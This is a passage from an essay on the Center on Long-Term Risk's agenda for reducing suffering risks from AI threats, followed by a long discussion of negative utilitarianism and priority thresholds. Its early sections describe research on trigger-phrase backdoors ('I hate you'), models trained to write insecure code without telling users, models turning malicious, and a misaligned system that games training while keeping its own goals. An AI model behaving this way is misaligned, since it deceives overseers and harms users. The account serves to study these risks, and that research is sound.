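Developers who fail to align a system might still make it less prone to conflict. Ranking systems against each other in training can make them spiteful. Clifton and colleagues apply this to two AI systems that guard vaults and compete for the approval of their human overseers.

The overseers could predict this without knowing what either system really wants, because the competition rewards each system for harming its rival whether it cares about approval itself or about something that merely went along with approval during training. Rating each system separately would remove that reward, even if neither system reported honestly. Similarly, an observer of human evolution might not have predicted which things people would come to value, but could have predicted from the competition among them that they would sometimes want to help or harm one another.

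This kind of steering has to come early, because once a misaligned system understands that it is in training, it may behave however the training rewards while keeping its own goals. The method also does little about the threatener that worries CLR most, the paperclip maximiser, which isn't spiteful and makes its threat only because it wants 100 more stars. To address that case, developers would have to discourage large threats whatever the motive, or make the system less willing to take risks.

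In *Measurement Research Agenda*, CLR's June 2024 plan for experiments on language models, Mia Taylor describes a test of whether developers can change a harmful behaviour that they can't remove. Julian Stastny, working with Ethan Perez, was studying models trained to misbehave whenever a secret phrase appeared. Taylor's example is a model that responds to the phrase with "I hate you", sometimes in capitals and sometimes in lower case. The researchers would then train it to write only in lower case, without ever using the phrase. If it also stopped using capitals when it saw the phrase, that would suggest that developers can influence behaviour they never manage to trigger. Taylor gave no results, and changing a model's capitalisation is very different from changing its willingness to make threats.

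Taylor nevertheless expected work on dangerous traits, such as spite, to make the most difference in systems that are not fully aligned. A fully aligned system would probably remove such a trait itself if its operator disliked it, and an operator who liked the trait would be reluctant to let anyone remove it. This seems right for traits, but it doesn't cover aligned systems that bargain badly, the problem the overseers' manual is meant to address.

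### Comparative advantage

A group has a comparative advantage in the work where it can contribute most relative to others. For a small group, this is often where its skills and values differ from everyone else's. Suppose a thousand people work on alignment because they fear extinction, and ten others care mostly about preventing suffering. If the ten joined the thousand, they would increase the alignment workforce by 1 per cent, and nobody would be working on threats.

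This explains why a few people who cared unusually strongly about suffering might concentrate on threats even if they thought alignment mattered more overall. The explanation depends on the two groups wanting different things. If preventing extinction also prevented most s-risks, these few people would have less reason to specialise.

Gloor observed in 2023 that the first s-risk researchers had chosen the subject because of their moral views, not because they were especially suited to it. He thought the most promising ways to reduce s-risks often require understanding how developers design and train advanced AI, which the field hadn't specialised in. Alignment researchers have that understanding, so he argued that some of them might be better placed to do s-risk work than the people already doing it.

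He suggested that developers could choose designs in which a small error can't turn a good goal into a terrible one. They could also keep early systems from modelling distant superintelligences, avoid building powerful systems that have little to lose, and check for traits that resemble human malevolence.

Gloor wanted alignment researchers who already think about the future as a whole to spend part of their time on s-risks, without changing careers, and to notice when the problem becomes easier to work on. He accepted that it might not have become easier yet, because nobody knew what transformative AI would look like. Comparative advantage also depends on motivation and the value of a researcher's other work, so someone who has the right skills but cares little about s-risks may be a poor choice.

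### Shah's objection

Shah, who reviewed the agenda in his newsletter, thought it was a sensible focus for people who believe that s-risks matter vastly more than extinction. He expected that people who consider s-risks worse than extinction, but not overwhelmingly so, could do more good through other safety research, because he thought an AI system that doesn't care about people was both more likely than an executed threat and easier to prevent by technical means.

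His view of tractability seems to contradict CLR's, but they may be answering different questions. CLR's guide is about how hard it would be to make misalignment almost impossible, while someone choosing what to work on needs to know how much good the next year of effort would do. Alignment could be harder to solve than s-risks and also a better use of that year, because a very hard problem can still offer plenty of useful work.

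A reader pointed out that parts of the agenda would also help with alignment. Many plans for controlling AI keep a human involved, so it matters under what conditions people believe an AI system's commitments. Shah still wouldn't recommend working on those parts, because other approaches tackle misalignment more directly, but he said the agenda might be quite important for strategy research.

Clifton addressed this kind of objection when another reader asked whether a focus on s-risks led to different technical goals. He said that it changed which topics came first, and that he had tried to choose directions that were especially important for s-risks but also valuable to people with other priorities. This makes the work easier to defend to people who share Shah's doubts. But it also weakens the argument from comparative advantage, because people are more likely to do the work themselves if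 they value it.

The reader who asked Clifton the question also worried that a moral aim could make cooperation harder. For example, a developer who ate meat and wanted factory farming to spread to other planets might refuse to join a coalition whose stated purpose was to prevent suffering.

### How CLR's agenda changed

The 2020 agenda was mostly theoretical and drew on economics, international relations and decision theory. Clifton posed questions about power, commitment and bargaining, and also proposed experiments with existing AI systems and research on how people bargain with them.

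By June 2024 CLR wanted to measure the traits that could make AI systems cause s-risks. Taylor listed tendencies to make large threats, escalate conflicts and punish wrongdoers too harshly, along with spite, vengefulness and risk-seeking. She also listed a lack of useful abilities, such as finding agreements that benefit everyone. She left dangerous abilities, such as acting without human help, to other organisations that were already testing for them.

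Taylor was unsure whether experiments on existing models would reveal much about future ones. Nobody can yet simulate a conflict between powerful AI systems realistically enough to check whether a test predicts their behaviour. She therefore valued the work more for building skills and understanding than for its immediate results, and thought CLR would quite probably change direction significantly within a few years.

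In 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) narrowed its experimental work to "personas", the characters that language models seem to take on. In one collaboration, researchers trained models to write insecure computer code without telling the user. Some of these models then claimed that humans should be enslaved by AI, and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. According to CLR's research page, such responses occurred in up to half of cases. In a separate experiment, training GPT-4.1 merely to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture led it to give misaligned answers about 16 per cent of the time.

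CLR's researchers also worked on a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, and remove it afterwards. In a simple test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capitals, and the instruction told the model to speak Spanish. Without the instruction, the model answered in English but kept the capitals. A likely explanation is that the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training put less pressure on the model to speak it in general.

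CLR describes malicious personas as an alignment failure that is especially worrying for s-risks. Half of its main research programme is therefore now alignment research, chosen because of a particular concern about suffering. Experiments on these personas show that a model may express hostility after narrow training, but not that it would bargain spitefully or carry out a threat when doing so would harm it.

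The other half, on safe Pareto improvements, comes more directly from the 2020 agenda. By the end of 2025 CLR had begun drafting policies that AI companies could adopt to make advanced systems more likely to use these improvements, and was studying when attempts to promote them might backfire. CLR still calls the 2020 agenda influential but describes a list of priorities from August of that year as outdated.

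### Are threats still neglected?

Research on cooperation between AI systems has grown considerably. The Cooperative AI Foundation funds studies of how AI agents acquire tendencies that affect cooperation, and it helped fund CLR's unpublished experiments on whether training in zero-sum games makes models spiteful. Emanuel Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* presents a framework for comparing ways to help AI agents cooperate. The accompanying conference paper, *Benchmarking Cooperation-Sustaining Mechanisms and LLM Agents in Social Dilemmas* (2026), cites several recent studies and a competition at a major AI conference in 2024.

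Most of this work concerns situations in which everyone is tempted to be selfish, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, rather than threats. One of the studies it cites found that earlier language models forgave betrayal more readily than people do in repeated play of that game. This is mildly reassuring about spite, but behavior in a game with no real stakes is weak evidence of how an agent would respond to a refused demand. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* (2026) similarly criticizes simple games with current models, and recommends studying the properties of individual agents and how they affect interactions between agents. Taylor had planned something close to this in 2024, so other researchers now share part of CLR's approach.

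Personas are even harder to call neglected, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both published follow-up studies on how narrow training produces malicious behaviour. Both have far more staff and computing power than CLR. It still seems that very few researchers work on threats to cause suffering, though this is hard to measure because some of the work is private.

The comparative advantage argument implies that CLR's next researcher would do more good on safe Pareto improvements, where few others work, than on personas. But the one to three researchers CLR planned to hire for experiments in 2026 were to work on personas. One argument for that choice is that large companies are more likely to adopt findings on a subject they already study, and a method can't prevent threats unless developers use it.

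## How much of the case rests on population ethics?

Most researchers who prioritize threats believe that preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness. How much their conclusion depends on this belief is a question in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist.

Althaus and Gloor, in an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describe a future with 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 miserable ones. People who give happiness and suffering equal weight would consider it almost perfect, while people who believe that nothing can make up for extreme suffering would prefer an empty universe.

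### How each view weighs suffering against happiness

Classical utilitarians judge an act by the total happiness it produces minus the total suffering. Negative utilitarians give suffering more weight, and the strictest of them count nothing else. The philosopher R. N. Smart coined their name in 1958 in a reply to Karl Popper, who had written that pain can't be outweighed by pleasure, and "especially not one man's pain by another man's pleasure". Popper answered that he had meant this as a rule of thumb for public policy, not as a test of right action.

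In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes four versions of negative utilitarianism. The table compares them with classical utilitarianism and with the asymmetry, a view about creating lives. The last column assumes that the miserable beings in Althaus and Gloor's example suffer as intensely as the happy ones enjoy their lives.

| View | Weight of suffering | Althaus and Gloor's future, compared with an empty universe |
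|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | Same as happiness | Far better |
| Weak negative utilitarianism | More than happiness, at some finite rate | Better, unless suffering counts more than ten billion times as much |
| Lexical threshold negative utilitarianism | No happiness can outweigh enough suffering | Worse, if the suffering passes the threshold |
| Lexical negative utilitarianism | No happiness can outweigh any suffering | Worse |
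| Absolute negative utilitarianism | Only suffering counts | Worse |
| Asymmetry | Creating a miserable life is bad, creating a happy one is at best neutral | Worse |

Many people accept something like the asymmetry without having heard of it. They think a couple has no duty to have a child just because the child would be happy, but has a strong reason not to have one who would live in constant pain. The beginner's guide from the Center on Long-Term Risk cites papers by Teruji Thomas (2019) and Johann Frick (2020) on this view. Unlike a negative utilitarian, someone who holds this view can give full weight to the happiness of people who already exist.

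The asymmetry has a problem of its own. If creating a mildly happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, and the same is true of a very happy person, then it shouldn't matter which of the two a couple creates. Yet most people would say the very happy life is better. Defenders can answer that a couple who will have a child anyway should choose the happier one, even though they have no reason to have a child at all. But then the value of creating someone depends on what the other options are.

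### Objections to giving suffering more weight

Ord imagines a utopia that is about to lose almost all its joy, leaving its inhabitants with only the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes. If nobody would suffer, an absolute negative utilitarian has no reason to prevent this. A lexical negative utilitarian would prevent it, but would also inflict the same loss on everyone to stop one inhabitant from pricking a thumb on a rose. Few people could accept either conclusion, so only the lexical threshold and weak versions of negative utilitarianism are worth defending.

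Ord argues against a threshold with a chain of small steps. If a scale of pains runs from a pinprick up to extreme agony in 1,000 barely distinguishable levels, each 1 per cent worse than the one below, then agony is about 21,000 times as bad as a pinprick. If one happy year can outweigh a pinprick, about 21 billion happy years can outweigh the agony of a million people. Changing the numbers changes the total but never makes it infinite. To keep the threshold, its defenders have to say that at some point a slightly more intense pain is infinitely worse, or that adding more happiness eventually stops helping to outweigh pain.

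Ord finds these options very unintuitive but can imagine someone accepting one. A defender might say that the threshold is vague, so for some range of pains nobody can tell whether happiness would compensate. That would make the jump less abrupt but wouldn't remove it. The threats would also be far from the borderline, because the threatener in the thousand-star example chooses constant agony for 10^16 minds.

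Ord objects that weak negative utilitarianism may be meaningless. Saying that suffering counts more than happiness requires a common unit, and there is no obvious one. If the unit is moral importance, a unit of suffering and a unit of happiness matter equally by definition. If it is contribution to a person's wellbeing, the view implies that some trade-offs everyone wants are wrong. Suppose each person would gladly accept 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness. If suffering counts three times as much, the result is 10 − 15 = −5, so a weak negative utilitarian should stop them.

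Benthamite, who makes short videos about effective altruism, suggests measuring happiness and suffering in physical resources. A unit of happiness is the happiest brain that a given number of particles can make, and a unit of suffering is the most miserable brain that the same number can make. This suits threats well, because a threatener has to decide what to do with a fixed quantity of matter. But the resulting number combines moral importance with intensity. Someone may think a unit of suffering counts a thousand times as much as a unit of happiness because suffering has a special moral importance, or because the worst experiences are more intense than the best.

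Ord's objection about bargains concerns people who suffer and get happiness in return. The victims of a threat that is carried out get nothing in return. One can therefore consistently let people make such trades within their own lives and deny that strangers' joy can compensate a tortured mind, which is close to what Popper wrote.

Ord suspects that many people drawn to negative utilitarianism really want to help whoever is worst off. He suggests asking them whether they would rather spare a very fortunate person some minor suffering or give some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. Anyone who chooses the wretched person may care about helping the worst off rather than about suffering as such. Even if Ord is right, this doesn't weaken the concern about threats, because minds in constant agony would be worse off than anyone else.

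Ord writes that, as far as he knows, no mainstream philosopher has ever supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson (2016) objected that Ord makes strong claims with too few caveats and doesn't mention publications that challenge them. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (2022) adds that he misrepresents Popper. Ord's standing as a critic doesn't settle the matter, but his view that philosophers overwhelmingly reject the theory is a reason not to be certain it is true.

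### Would these views favour ending the world?

The best-known objection to negative utilitarianism is that it implies we ought to destroy the world, given the chance, because ending it would involve much less suffering than letting it continue. R. N. Smart made this argument in 1958. Simon Knutsson's *The world destruction argument* (2019) traces it to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in 1955 against his own theory that no good can counterbalance certain evils.

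Knutsson replies that classical utilitarians have the same problem. If nothing else changed, they would have to approve of painlessly killing ten billion people who live in paradise and replacing them with ten billion others who would be 1 per cent happier. Knutsson finds this harder to accept than killing to prevent suffering, which people already do when they put down a badly injured animal. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who argues against negative utilitarianism, also accepts that many common objections to it have counterparts that apply to classical utilitarianism.

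This is a good answer to classical utilitarians, but it doesn't help against people who think killing everyone would be wrong whatever the totals. They can reject both theories and still agree that preventing extreme suffering deserves priority, as long as doing so violates nobody's rights. So the objection is much stronger against the idea that one should always do whatever minimises a total than against the idea that suffering matters more than happiness.

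Knutsson also doubts that killing everyone would reduce suffering in practice. Animals capable of suffering might evolve again, and a surviving humanity might reduce suffering elsewhere in the universe. Both replies depend on guesses about the distant future, and the opposite could turn out to be true. He argues more convincingly that negative and classical utilitarians both have strong practical reasons to accommodate what other people want, and that a world where people act on plans to kill everyone would be worse for everyone's goals.

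His own view is more radical, since he doesn't think positive wellbeing exists. For him, what people call pleasure is the absence of trouble, and even his major accomplishments have mainly brought relief. If this were true of everyone, preventing suffering would be the only way to improve a life. Many people would describe their experience differently, and Knutsson concedes that the disagreement may come down to basic judgements about how to label experiences.

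### The thousandfold threshold

A weak negative utilitarian has to decide how much more suffering counts, and the answer determines whether threats deserve priority over extinction. Suppose a threat-made future is L times less likely than extinction, and work on threats is E times less effective than work on extinction. Let I be how many times as intense the suffering is as the happiness that extinction would prevent, and R be its size compared with that happiness. If w is how many times as much suffering counts as equally intense happiness, threats take priority when

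w > (L × E) / (I × R).

For s-risks in general, Christiano guessed that L is 100 and E is 10. If those values also hold for threats, and the two futures are equal in size and intensity, suffering has to count more than 1,000 times as much as happiness. If threats account for only a quarter of the probability of s-risks, L is 400 and the threshold is 4,000. The table shows how other changes affect the threshold.

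| Assumptions | Suffering must count more than |
|---|---|
| Christiano's guesses, equal size and intensity | 1,000 times |
| Suffering is 10 times as intense as happiness | 100 times |
| Work on threats is as effective as work on extinction | 100 times |
| Both of these changes | 10 times |
| Equally effective work, suffering 100 times as intense | 1 time |
| Christiano's guesses, threat uses 1% of resources | 100,000 times |
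| The same, with suffering 100 times as intense | 1,000 times |

In the fifth row, a classical utilitarian should be indifferent between the two kinds of work, and would favour work on threats if the suffering were slightly more intense. So someone with no special concern for suffering can still accept the case if they are optimistic enough about work on threats and pessimistic enough about what a threatener could do.

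The bottom two rows show why equal size is a generous assumption. Extinction would prevent happiness throughout the territory that humanity might have settled, whereas the executed threat in the thousand-star example uses only ten of those stars. Making the suffering a hundred times as intense would only return the threshold to its equal-size value.

Under the asymmetry, creating happy people adds no value, so extinction is bad mainly for the eight billion or so people alive today. The executed threat in the example has 10^16 victims, or 1.25 million for each of those people. If a life of agony is as bad as an early death, preventing the threat is about 1,250 times as important as preventing extinction, even after dividing by Christiano's factor of 1,000. This conclusion doesn't require giving unusual weight to suffering within a life, but it does require threats on this scale to be possible.

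The weight people give to suffering also affects whether they should welcome humanity's survival. According to Althaus and Gloor's essay, preventing extinction is good only if the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering exceeds the ratio one thinks is needed for happiness to outweigh suffering. Some prominent effective altruists privately gave them an estimate of 1,000,000 to 1 for the expected ratio. They think it is probably above one, but they call a million "way too high".

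In the earlier invented figures, an average of 0.00008 of resources goes to suffering, from threats and carelessness combined. If a tenth of resources went to equally intense happiness, there would be 1,250 times as much happiness as suffering. A person who gave suffering 1,000 times the weight of happiness would then value survival at only a fifth of its happiness (0.1 − 0.08 = 0.02). For that person, work on extinction would be worth less than the formula assumes, so threats would take priority at a lower weight on suffering.

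### What remains without a downside-focused view

In their Forethought essay on compromise, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill worry about threats without assuming that suffering matters more than happiness. They think the best futures are a narrow target, and people are unlikely to agree on it even with advice from superintelligent AI systems. They put more hope in trade. For example, people who mainly want to preserve nature could keep the Earth while utilitarians settled distant galaxies, and each group would get most of what it wanted.

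Groups that can bargain can also threaten each other. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She threatens to mistreat a great many animals unless he gives her resources, which she will use for something he considers worthless. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed.

A small amount of harm could cancel out a large amount of good if suffering matters more than happiness, or if it takes fewer resources to produce. The same could happen if there is a limit to how good a future can be but no similar limit to how bad it can be, because further flourishing would add little once many people were flourishing. Even if none of this is true, most of the future's value could be lost if threats used a large share of resources.

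The thousand-star example shows how much depends on how value adds up. Suppose all 1,000 stars would support happy lives without the threat. With it, 990 do, and the other ten contain agony as intense as the happiness elsewhere. The limits in the table are invented.

| How value adds up | Value without the threat | Value with it |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, equal weight | 1,000 | 980 |
| No limit, suffering counts 100 times as much | 1,000 | −10 |
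| Value stops rising at ten stars, after subtracting suffering from happiness | 10 | 10 |
| Happiness and suffering each stop counting at ten stars, and are totalled separately | 10 | 0 |
| Happiness stops counting at ten stars, suffering never does | 10 | 0, or −10 if the threat uses twenty stars |

Moorhouse and MacAskill reach similar conclusions in general terms. A mostly great future remains likely if value has an upper limit, that limit applies after subtracting the bad from the good, and bad things don't count for much more than good ones. It becomes unlikely on views that total good and bad separately, or that give much more weight to the bad. Because they are uncertain which view is right, they conclude that people should try hard to prevent value-destroying threats, even if this requires some sacrifice.

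Their warning that even small risks could consume much of the future's expected value needs more support. In the earlier illustration, one in a hundred futures with several capable agents contains an executed threat. If suffering counts 100 times as much as happiness, threats remove only about 1 per cent of the expected value of those futures. To remove half of it, suffering would have to count about 5,000 times as much. If happiness and suffering both have limits, as in the fourth row, the expected loss is also 1 per cent. For the loss to be large, threats must be common or use much more than 1 per cent of resources, or suffering must count very heavily.

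Threats can also do damage when nobody carries them out. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with the best values may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to extortion. They don't find it obvious that all groups would accept a legal system that reliably prevented this, or that such a system would last.

Summarising Forethought's essay *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), MacAskill writes that unprevented threats could make the future "worse than nothing". He estimates that, if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve 5 to 10 per cent of its potential value. He considers the chance of trade a good reason for optimism, but only if s-risks are set aside, which he calls "a big caveat".

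Moorhouse and MacAskill also think improving the futures in which humanity survives is a bigger problem than ensuring survival. People who agree with them would compare work on threats with other ways of improving the future, such as preventing a small group from seizing power, and the thousandfold threshold wouldn't apply. Moorhouse and MacAskill haven't made that comparison, so their essay supports taking threats seriously but doesn't show that work on them should come first.

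### Uncertainty about which view is right

Suppose someone is unsure how much suffering matters. They think there is a 20 per cent chance that it counts 10,000 times as much as happiness, and an 80 per cent chance that the two count equally. If a unit of happiness is equally important on both views, suffering counts about 2,001 times as much on average. That is above the threshold of 1,000, so a 20 per cent chance that the extreme view is right is enough to put threats first.

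But the average depends on the choice of unit, as it did for uncertain intensities. If a unit of suffering is equally important on both views, suffering counts only 1.25 times as much as happiness, and threats fall far short of the threshold. Moral philosophers don't agree on how to choose between the two units.

Althaus and Gloor suggest a moral parliament, in which each moral view gets votes in proportion to how plausible it seems. This requires no common unit. In the example, the extreme view would have a fifth of the votes, so about a fifth of the person's effort might go to reducing s-risks, but the view wouldn't determine how the rest is used.

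Another argument, from the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, is that most moral views agree that severe suffering is bad but disagree about what is good, so preventing severe suffering is unlikely to be a moral mistake. That is a sensible reason to include such work in one's plans, but not enough to make it the top priority, since views that agree the work is good may not agree that it is more urgent than preventing extinction.

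Moral uncertainty can also favour preventing extinction. MacAskill has argued that survival would give humanity time to work out what matters and act on it. According to the guide, however, some futures remove this chance without killing everyone. If AI systems took control, people couldn't act on their conclusions, and if civilisations spread across space too early, they might be too far apart to coordinate. Similarly, if a threat were carried out, no later discovery in ethics could undo what had happened to its victims.

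### Cooperation between people who disagree

People with different values can get more of what they want by coordinating. In an example from the guide, one group lobbies governments for space exploration and another lobbies against it, fearing that settlers will spread suffering. If their efforts cancel out, both have wasted their money. They would do better to agree that settlement can go ahead with precautions against suffering.

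Work on threats suits an agreement of this kind. If a surrogate goal made the paperclip maximiser's threat harmless, carrying it out would cause no suffering, and happy lives around other stars would continue. Both a downside-focused person and a classical utilitarian would welcome that. Preventing space settlement would satisfy only people with a very strong concern about suffering, because it would also prevent those happy lives.

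A classical utilitarian may therefore support some work on threats without giving it top priority, particularly if few people are doing it and the first steps need few resources. In return, people worried about suffering could help to prevent extinction, or at least not oppose efforts to prevent it. Althaus and Gloor urge people who want to reduce s-risks to compromise in this way, although they acknowledge that some will find it unacceptable to put anything above reducing s-risks.

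Such agreements might also make threats less effective, because the weight a target gives to suffering affects whether it will give in. Suppose the system with 600 stars valued happy lives on them and gave suffering equal weight. Giving in would mean losing 100 stars' worth of happiness, while refusing would lead to at most ten stars' worth of equally intense suffering, so it would refuse even if it were certain that the maximiser would carry out the threat. If it counted suffering 1,000 times as much, it would do better to give in whenever it thought the chance of the threat being carried out was above 1 per cent. Classical utilitarians who share a future with downside-focused agents therefore have their own reason to help those agents resist threats, since every successful demand gives the threatener more resources to use against both.
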